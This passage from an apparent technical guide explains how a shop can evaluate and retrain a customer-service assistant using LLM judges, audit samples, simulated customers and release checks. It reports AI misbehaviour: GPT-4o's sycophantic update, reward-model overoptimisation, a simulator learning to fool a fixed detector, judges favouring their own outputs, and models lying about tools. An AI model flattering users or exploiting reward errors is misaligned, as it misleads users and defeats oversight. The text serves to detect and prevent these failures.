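Here n is the 500 audited replies and N is the 100,000 that the judge labelled. If people and the judge disagree on 10% of the sample, the judge must have passed 40 replies that people rejected and rejected 10 that people passed. The variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096, and the margin is about 2.7 points. With the human labels alone, the margin is 3.1 points, so adding the judge's 100,000 labels narrows it as much as about 160 more human labels would.

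The calculation requires a random sample of the conversations the judge labelled. The shop also can't use the audited items as examples in the judge's prompt, because the judge would then label them more accurately than the rest and the correction would be too small.

A different correction estimates how often the judge passes good replies and rejects bad ones, then uses those rates to calculate the true pass rate from the judge's overall pass rate. In this example, it gives 87% with a margin of about 4.7 points, which is wider than the margin from human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only for certain combinations of judge accuracy and true score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered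 inference has a smaller error than this correction when both samples are large.

### Why the judge saves so few labels

A tuned version of the method gives a weak judge less influence, so with the right tuning it is at least as precise as human labels alone. For the shop, the best setting multiplies the difference between the judge's two averages by about 0.69. The estimate becomes 85.7%, and the margin shrinks to 2.6 points.

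Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail labels, no unbiased method can do better than this tuned version with a uniformly random sample. The most that it can multiply the value of the human labels is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's on individual items.

| ρ² | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 625 |
| 0.4 | 833 |
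| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 |

The shop's judge agrees with people on 90% of replies, but its ρ² is only 0.31, so the correction makes the 500 human labels as informative as about 720 at most. People rejected 75 of the 500 replies, and the judge caught only 35 of those, so its labels add little information about the failure rate. Arawjo suggests using the correction when ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

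By the same formula, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at best double the value of the human labels, because its ρ² can't exceed 0.5. For example, an assistant might fail on one reply in 100, and the judge might also be wrong on one in 100. Even if the judge catches every failure, which is close to the best case, its errors are all false alarms, so half of its rejections are wrong.

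A better judge raises the limit only if it improves faster than the assistant. If it makes a fifth as many errors as the assistant, its labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most ten. The actual gain is often much smaller. On a multiple-choice test and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading 2024 models judged a much weaker one. The gain can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as when the judge only has to check whether a reply includes a crisis line's number.

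The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't show which of the judge's labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them would still learn the judge's mistakes. If the reviewers don't know the damage rule, the correction will move the judge's average towards their error.

### Giving every item a known chance of review

Every item should have a known, non-zero probability of human review, recorded in the log. The probabilities can differ, so reviewers can still spend most of their time on doubtful or dangerous cases. Because the team sets the probabilities itself, it can use them directly for inverse-propensity weighting instead of estimating them.

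For example, the shop could divide a week's 10,000 conversations into three groups and spread its 500 reviews over them. Damage claims that the judge flagged for safety go in the first row only.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Chance of review | Faulty replies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety flags | 240 | 240 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Damage claims | 100 | 60 | 60% | 12 | 20 |
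| Everything else | 9,660 | 200 | 2.1% | 4 | 193 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 56 | 253 |

Reviewers found faults in 56 of the 500 replies, or 11%, but the weighted estimate for all conversations is only 2.5%. This estimate is imprecise because most of it comes from the four faulty replies in the last group, each of which stands for about 48 replies. The true number of faulty replies in that group could be from about 50 to 490. But if the shop had reviewed only flags and damage claims, it would have estimated 60 faulty replies and missed about three-quarters of the estimated total. No weighting could have corrected this, because the remaining conversations would have had no chance of review.

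When the program draws the sample, it should record each conversation's group and chance of review. It should later add whether the reviewer answered or skipped. Suppose a manager cuts the review rate for damage claims from 60% to 30% during a busy month. Each faulty reply that reviewers find should then count as 3.3 instead of 1.7. If nobody recorded the change, the dashboard would show damage errors falling by half.

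## Testing new versions on simulated users

An audit sample shows how well the current assistant serves the shop's customers, but a new version hasn't served any yet. Before release, the shop can test it in three ways. In a replay, the new version writes the next reply in a logged conversation. In a simulation, a language model plays a customer and talks to the new version. In a contest, two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the winner, and that choice also serves as a preference label.

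### Replaying logged conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay logged conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. They keep the start of each conversation and replace the old model's next reply with one from the new model. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

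Replay works for a single reply because real people wrote the customer's earlier messages. After that reply, the log no longer fits the conversation. Suppose the old assistant asked the customer with the cracked lamp for a photograph, and the customer sent one. If the new version asks for the delivery date instead and the shop keeps replaying the log, the customer's next message will still be the photograph. The new version may then look confused only because the logged message doesn't answer its question.

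One answer is to replay the log up to an important turn, then have the new version continue the conversation with a simulated user. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried this at Meta and compared the results with randomised experiments on real users. A classifier scored each reply by how likely the user was to return within six hours. Scoring only the first new reply gave an F1 of 68.2% for predicting which versions would raise or lower engagement. The F1 rose to 81.9% with three simulated turns but fell to 76.2% with eight. On a broader set of experiments, the gain from three turns was smaller and could have been due to chance.

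The same researchers found that the classifier's raw score can favour the wrong version, as it did in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. A formula fitted to earlier experiments removed all 31 errors, mainly by accounting for whether the new model was in a more capable tier than the old one. When both models were in the same tier, the formula's advantage over the raw score was small and uncertain. Engagement is also a doubtful goal for a shop, since a customer may come back within six hours because the first reply didn't help.

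A simulated customer trained on the logs may still reflect the old assistant's behaviour. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy one item 20% of the time when it is recommended, and the other 80%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations end in a purchase. Developers often label each conversation with its outcome and train the simulator to act out the label. That simulator still buys half the time, so a new version that always recommends the better item scores 50% when its true rate is 80%.

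A label such as "ends up frustrated" causes a similar problem. If the old assistant's bad answers caused the frustration, the simulated customer may get angry even at a perfect answer. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving the simulator traits the customer had before the conversation, such as impatience, or updating the simulated customer's mood turn by turn.

Weighting the simulated conversations to match real ones works poorly when they are long. If the mismatch adds a variance of at least η to the weights at each of T turns, then

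variance of the weights ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

With η at 0.1, 1,000 simulated conversations are worth at most about 620 after five turns and 150 after twenty.

### Contests between models

In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) used contests between models to produce training data without human labellers. Their model and several stronger ones answered the same prompts, and a Llama 3 judge scored each pair of answers in both orders. When their model lost, the winner's answer became an example for it to imitate. In later stages, the winning and losing answers became preference pairs. They repeated the process three times, and the model improved each time.

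In one study, an AI judge's rankings of models were 98.79% consistent, on average, with those of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. A million contests would take an estimated nine days on 16 processors, compared with about a year for human votes. But a judge can rank models correctly and still mislabel many individual pairs of answers, and training uses those pairs. The prompts also came from existing datasets, so no customer, real or simulated, reacted to the answers.

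### A task with a simulated customer

To test a whole conversation, the shop needs a customer who responds to what the new version writes. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (tau-bench), from Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, the simulated customer has instructions to swap a desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, get the difference on a gift card and find out the total refund. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. It has to identify the customer, find the order, check what the policy allows, look up the cheapest lamp and make the change. A program then checks whether the database matches the single correct result specified in the task and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. The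 agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

The shop could write a task about the cracked lamp in which the customer knows that the box stayed shut for 34 days and sends a photograph only if asked. The correct final database contains a replacement order, so a polite refusal, which leaves the database unchanged, scores 0. But if the person who wrote the task mistakenly believed that the 30-day limit applied to damaged goods, the refusal would score 1.

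Simulated customers also make mistakes, and these can look like the agent's. In a 2025 version of the benchmark, Sierra reduced such mistakes in telecom tasks by limiting the customer to certain tools and to facts it could observe.

### Comparing simulated customers with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, collecting three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent for both people and models.

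Their index of similarity averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: how customers write, how they give information, how they express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. Each behaviour score averages several measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, then

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 48. Of the other two scores, one compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the other compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent.

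DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. The table compares its scores with those the researchers got by comparing separate groups of people with one another.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Doubt and clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
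| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two-thirds of the gap comes from writing style and ratings, so the average doesn't reliably show how far a simulator will distort success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall but 91.4 for success rates, almost the same as people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

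Most simulators were too cooperative. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People complained more directly when something went wrong, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

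The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with real people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with these simulators. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the tasks.

The models' ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, compared with people's ratings, and its overall performance by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

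τ-bench's automatic score had little connection with people's opinions. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty tasks may explain some of this, and the score doesn't separate completing a request from correctly refusing it. But customers can't see the database. If the agent promises a new lamp and never creates the order, the customer leaves happy and the database check catches the failure. The shop should keep both measures and look into conversations where they disagree.

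### Success rates across four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulator and its assistant together could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

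The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The error in the table is the average gap between the simulated and human success rates across the six levels. All the participants included in the table were aged 18 to 34.

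| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated customers matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants least well. Differences in success between countries could have been due to chance, but the gap between speakers of Standard American English and African American English was statistically significant and grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52.1% with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American English speakers, although there were only 22 people in the African American English group. The shop could see a good average in simulation while the assistant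 failed many older customers.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Simulation may therefore lead a team to focus on the agent's own mistakes rather than on misunderstandings with customers, which the agent might prevent by communicating more clearly.

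The two studies found errors in different directions. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators produced success rates that were too high overall. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants.

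Part of this pattern probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. Some tasks failed five times in a row just by chance, and would do better with any new set of customers. The studies also used different agents and different mixes of tasks.

The mix of tasks alone can determine whether simulation underestimates or overestimates success with people. If 80% of the shop's test tasks were like the hardest ones and 20% were like those with a 60% simulated success rate, the overall success rate would be 12% in simulation and about 32% with people. With the proportions reversed, it would be 48% in simulation and about 37% with people. So the shop can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a fixed number of points taken from another study.

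### Rare cases and better simulators

These errors matter less when the aim is to find failures. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that live tests are expensive and expose real people to an untested system. If one in 10,000 of the shop's customers mentions wanting to die, the logs will contain about one such conversation a week. A simulator can produce 200 variations in an afternoon and reuse them to test the next version. A dangerous reply to a plausible message is worth fixing even if the rest of the simulated conversation is unrealistic. If all 200 replies are safe, the failure rate is probably below 1.5%, but only for customers who write like the simulated ones.

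Asking a simulator to behave more like a person has given mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed doubt about twice as often as people do, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use fewer polite phrases. This reduced the error for African American English speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for Standard American English speakers and Nigerian participants.

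Editing a model's weights seems to make simulated users more realistic than prompting does. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a standard simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Editing the model's weights closed the gap in behaviour, which prompting couldn't do.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 on real users' messages and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The simulator earned rewards for conveying everything in its instructions, ending the conversation at the right time and fooling a classifier trained to distinguish it from real users. The researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned tricks that fooled a fixed one.

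A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this standard 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. This is a large improvement, although passing one of three detectors is a fairly easy test. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave them an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0 cost about $0.11 per 100 valid conversations.

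Discarding the invalid conversations would introduce selection bias. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 91% of tasks with one piece of information to convey and about 13% of those with seven. A shop that tested equal numbers of each kind of task and kept only the valid conversations would have about seven times as many simple conversations as complicated ones. Gul and colleagues trained the simulator only on chatbot conversations, so it may do worse with an agent that looks up orders and changes them.

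*ConvApparel* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulator reacts plausibly to a system that behaves differently from the one in its training data. The shop could build its simulator from chats with the current assistant, then have both people and the simulator talk to a deliberately curt assistant. If people give up after two replies and the simulator continues for ten, the simulator's results for a curt new version will be misleading.

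### Calibrating simulation with a small human run

Suppose the shop writes 200 scenarios: 100 ordinary requests, 50 damage claims and 50 dangerous situations. Each scenario needs hidden facts about the customer and a correct final result, which someone who knows the policy should check. The shop then runs the old and new versions against the same two or three simulators, keeping the simulators' prompts unchanged.

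The failures are the most useful result. For each one, a reviewer decides whether the assistant, the simulated customer or the scenario's expected result was at fault. The shop fixes the assistant if it refused the cracked lamp, but if the simulated customer didn't mention the damage, the shop fixes the simulator and runs the scenario again.

Comparing versions is safer than relying on one success rate, because some of the simulator's errors affect both versions equally. The comparison fails when the new version changes something the simulator can't test. For example, if the new version is better at getting details from people who write three words at a time, a simulator that gives every detail in its first message will show no improvement.

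The shop can check the simulated comparison with a small test on real people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a subset of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. The shop could draw 40 of its 200 scenarios at random, in proportion to each kind, and have five people play each one with both versions, for a total of 400 conversations. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, four tasks were expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. At that rate, the test would take roughly 60 hours and cost about $900 at $15 an hour. The participants should resemble the shop's customers in age and way of speaking, and the shop should check the results for each group separately.

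| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success, all 200 scenarios | 70% | 78% |
| Simulated success, the 40 scenarios | 71% | 80% |
| Success with people, the 40 scenarios | 60% | 66% |
| Corrected estimate for all 200 | 59% | 64% |

The last row uses the human results to correct the simulated ones, just as an audit corrects a judge's average. The new version's corrected success rate is 78 + (66 − 80) = 64%. The correction reduces the estimated improvement from eight points to five. With 200 human conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference between versions is at least nine points, so we can't confirm from this run that the new version is better. We can conclude that each version succeeds much less often with humans than with simulated users.

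Even the 64% doesn't predict how the new version will do after release, because half the scenarios are damage claims or dangerous situations, which are rare in real traffic. Suppose the new version succeeds on 76% of ordinary requests, 40% of damage claims and 64% of dangerous situations. If damage claims make up 1% of real conversations and dangerous situations 0.1%, its overall success rate would be about 76%. People playing customers also have no broken lamp or money at stake, so they may be more patient than real customers. To estimate success after release, the shop needs a limited trial that randomly assigns real customers to the old or new version. Li and colleagues at Meta calculate offline scores without any simulated turns and use them to choose which versions to try first, but they likewise rely on randomised experiments to decide what to launch.

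## Repeated retraining and the decision to release

A randomised trial measures how one new version treats real customers. But the shop retrains every month, and each version's conversations become training data for the next. An error that would do limited damage in one round can therefore grow with each retraining.

Suppose the judge doesn't know the damage rule. When customers report after day 30 that goods arrived broken, it passes every refusal and fails every offer of a replacement. Training on its labels makes the assistant refuse more often, and the same judge then grades the result. Four versions might turn out like this:

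| Version | Claims wrongly refused | Judge's pass rate | Correct replies | Pairs in which the two drafts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 3 | 85% | 85% | 15% | 26% |
| 4 | 97% | 97% | 3% | 6% |

The judge's pass rate triples while correct replies almost disappear. The error also becomes harder to correct, because a preference label can favour a replacement only if one draft offers it and the other doesn't. If each draft refuses with probability q, the fraction of such pairs is 2q(1 − q). Reviewers who compare drafts for 60 damage claims a week would get about 25 useful pairs from version 1 but only three or four from version 4. By then, support agents would have to write the correct replies, or the shop would have to use an older version to generate one draft in each pair.

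### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. *UDA* (2025) compares judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On a public set of chatbot questions, the gap ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrate themselves.

Some of this apparent bias has a simpler cause. A model that gets a question wrong will often struggle to grade answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose it. They then swapped in another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and measured again:

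self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time. Only the 23-point difference is self-preference. When GPT-4 compared news summaries, it favored other models, picking its own worse summaries 49% of the time and theirs about 67%. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias measured by earlier methods remained.

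The correction can also change which judge looks most biased. On general instructions, the uncorrected figures for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 fell from 38% to 25% to 22% as the models got larger, while the corrected figures rose from 5 to 9 to 12 points. The judges were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, and other models decided which answer was better on the subjective tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

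If the shop switches to another company's judge, it removes only the self-preference. A judge with Llama's weaknesses but no self-preference would still pick the wrong answer 42% of the time on questions it couldn't answer itself. Giving the judge the damage rule is therefore likely to help more than switching to another company's judge.

### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the trained copies with one another.

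Their leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates the two judges give that student. The last column below converts the scores into wins, assuming the two students are equally good.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score | Wins the judge gives the related student |
|---|---|---|
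| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

These scores come from the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. There was almost no leakage between the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so a company can't assume that its own judge has a bias of this size.

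The leakage score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when students imitated the large models' answers, but 5.2% when they learned from the large models' choices between two answers. For the shop, a judge that only picks the better draft is less of a problem than one that also writes replies for the assistant to imitate. Leakage rose steadily with the share of model-written training data, with no safe threshold. If that share grows every month, the judge's scores can rise even if the assistant doesn't improve.

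Asking the judge whether it recognises its student won't solve this, because the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier, however, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The clues seem to be largely stylistic, since rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human labels, changing the prompt left the judge's bias at about 18 points, while adjusting its scores using held-out examples cut it to 7.3 points.

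### Over-optimising the reward model

Even without favouritism, training can exploit mistakes in the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward almost always keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises for a time and then often falls. This happens because the assistant drifts towards replies unlike any that reviewers compared, where the reward model's scores are mostly guesses. For example, if reviewers slightly preferred replies with an apology, the assistant may end up apologising in every sentence.

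Repeating the cycle can reduce this problem if reviewers label the new replies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training. A large reward model stood in for human labellers, and each round added its labels on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the assistant's true score fell below zero when training continued too long. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive, and the gap between learned and true rewards had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

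Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample from all rounds. Restarting the assistant from its original version each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's version. An assistant that continued from an over-optimised version didn't recover, even with a newly trained reward model.

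The models were tiny by current standards, and the labels always came from the same source that defined true quality. If the shop's labels come from a judge without the damage rule, four rounds of retraining will make the reward model reproduce the judge's mistake more closely.

Keeping old labels also helped at Airbnb, where Zhao and colleagues found that retraining on old and new annotations together, instead of new ones alone, raised the share of relevant articles in the top eight by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. Airbnb's method continued training from the previous version of the model, unlike Wolf and colleagues' safest one. But these gains were in finding articles, where a model has less room to exploit a reward than when it writes replies.

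### Training on the assistant's own replies

Keeping old data also helps to preserve variety. Suppose 20% of the replies that people wrote for the shop first ask the customer for something, such as a photograph. A judge keeps 90% of the replies that answer at once but only 60% of those that ask. If each version learns only from the last version's surviving replies, the ratio of asking to answering falls by a third every cycle. After five cycles it is

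0.25 × (2/3)^5 ≈ 0.033

so only about 3% of replies ask for anything. If the shop keeps all its earlier data and adds an equal batch each cycle, the share is still about 13%. The loss is slower, but it continues because the judge keeps removing the same kind of reply.

Chance can also change the mix, even with a perfectly fair filter. Suppose each version copies the proportions in its training data exactly, and the shop samples n of its replies to train the next. If σ² is the variance of a single reply, the variance of the accumulated error after k cycles is roughly

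replacing the data: k × σ² / n

keeping all of it: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × σ² / n

The sum in the second formula never exceeds 1.65, because each new batch is a smaller part of the data. With 500 replies per cycle, a share that started at 20% will typically be off by about eight percentage points after 20 cycles if the shop replaces its data, and by just over two if it keeps everything.

However, old labels can become wrong. If the shop extends the limit for damage claims from 60 to 90 days, every label that rewarded refusing a damage claim on day 75 would train the model to follow the wrong rule. The shop should keep those conversations but have someone relabel them.

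### Checks that can stop retraining

Shopify has its judges label each new model's traffic, then feeds that traffic back into training. Its engineers checked the model's refusals by hand, but their post does not specify what result would stop the next round of training. A company that retrains this often should write down such limits before it sees the scores, because a bad result is easy to explain away when a release is due.

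The shop needs a gold set whose items never enter training, whether directly, as examples in the judge's prompt, or as near-copies from the logs. Developers can still make the set less reliable by using it to choose between versions. If they test ten equally good versions on 400 items and keep the one with the highest score, luck alone can raise that score by up to about 2.7 points. They should choose between versions on a different set and replace part of the gold set every few months.

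Each cycle also needs fresh human labels on the new version's replies, from reviewers who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. A random audit sample can supply these labels. The most useful number to track is the judge's pass rate minus the reviewers' pass rate, because it grows when measured quality rises and real quality doesn't.

Suppose reviewers check 800 random replies a month and disagree with the judge on 10% of them. Even if nothing has changed, the disagreement rate in a later month will be at least 1.5 points higher than in the first month about 17% of the time, and at least three points higher about 3% of the time, so three points is a reasonable limit. The shop should compare each month with the first, because a rate that rises by one point a month would never look alarming compared with the month before.

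| Monthly check | The shop stops retraining if |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate minus reviewers', on 800 random replies | The gap is three points wider than in the first month |
| Damage claims, 240 checked, of which about 48 are normally faulty | More than 62 are faulty, which happens by chance about 1% of the time |
| Dangerous situations in the gold set | A reviewer confirms any reply that could cause severe harm |
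| Replies that ask the customer for something | Their share falls to half the original level and customers' requests haven't changed |

A new policy or a new judge, including an update from the judge's supplier, requires another test before the next round. If the policy changes, someone has to correct the affected gold labels first, or the test will reward the judge for following the old policy. If the judge changes, the shop should run the old and new judges on the same replies for one cycle. Otherwise, a change in the judge's strictness will look like a change in the assistant's quality.

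When a check fails, the shop keeps the current version or returns to an earlier one, and removes or redoes the labels the judge has produced since the last good check. This is only possible if the log records which judge and which policy version produced each label.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Monitoring is little use if the people who decide on a release don't act on the results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

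OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

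The offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

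OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

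The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to seek, so it wasn't an independent check. At the shop, an assistant that promised refunds to everyone would do well both in training on customers' ratings and in a test that counted those ratings. The expert testers had different information, but they had no number to weigh against the other results.

Blocking every release that someone finds slightly odd would be impractical, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers raise such concerns about harmless updates. But a vague objection can still be tested quickly. Testers could have written 100 prompts in which the user is clearly wrong and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. If agreement had risen from 20% to 40%, the increase would have been very unlikely to be due to chance.

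After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight and consider a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI published these commitments within a week of the rollback, so they aren't evidence that a later warning changed a release.

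### When a release review counts as oversight

A reviewer prevents harm only if several things go right in sequence:

share of faults stopped = share seen × share recognised × share reported in time × share acted on

Each share applies to the faults that remain from the step before. If reviewers at the shop see 60% of faults, recognise 80% of those, report 75% of those in time and persuade the manager to act on half, they stop only 18% of all faults. Perfect recognition would raise this to 22.5%, while acting on every report would raise it to 36%. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong and said so before the launch, but the company acted on none of their reports.

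To see faults, reviewers need information that didn't come from the judge or the training signal. The shop's manager should read some damage claims and talk to the support agents, as well as look at the average score. An assistant's own summary of its test results wouldn't be enough.

Reviewers also need time to find faults before a release. If 0.1% of the replies that the judge passes are dangerous, the 800 random checks made in the month before the next release have a 45% chance of including none of them. Airbnb cut its retraining cycle from months to weeks, which gets corrections to customers sooner but can leave less time to find new faults. The shop could retrain monthly and release only every second or third version.

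Someone must be able to stop the release without first convincing others that the evidence is strong enough. For example, the head of support could have the power to delay any release by a week, during which the team must test the objection. A delay is less disruptive than a permanent veto, so people are more likely to use it.

Without a record of what reviewers catch, it is hard to tell whether they reviewed carefully or just signed off. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an interviewee warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". The anchoring experiments support this warning. Crowd workers who saw GPT-4's labels first accepted most of them, and telling them the labels came from AI made little difference. A manager who sees a dashboard of passing checks before deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position.

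A long run of approvals is weak evidence of whether the manager's review works. Suppose one version in ten has a serious fault and the manager notices half of these. There would be a 29% chance of no objections in two years of monthly releases. The shop can learn more by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault, such as one trained without the damage rule, and checking whether the manager stops it. Stopping five out of five would suggest a true catch rate of at least 55%. The shop should also record every real objection, whether it was correct, and whether it changed the release.

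### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's rules on training data and human oversight cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. An assistant that handles returns probably isn't high-risk. But the category includes tools for managing workers, so the shop should take legal advice before using the judge's scores to evaluate its support agents.

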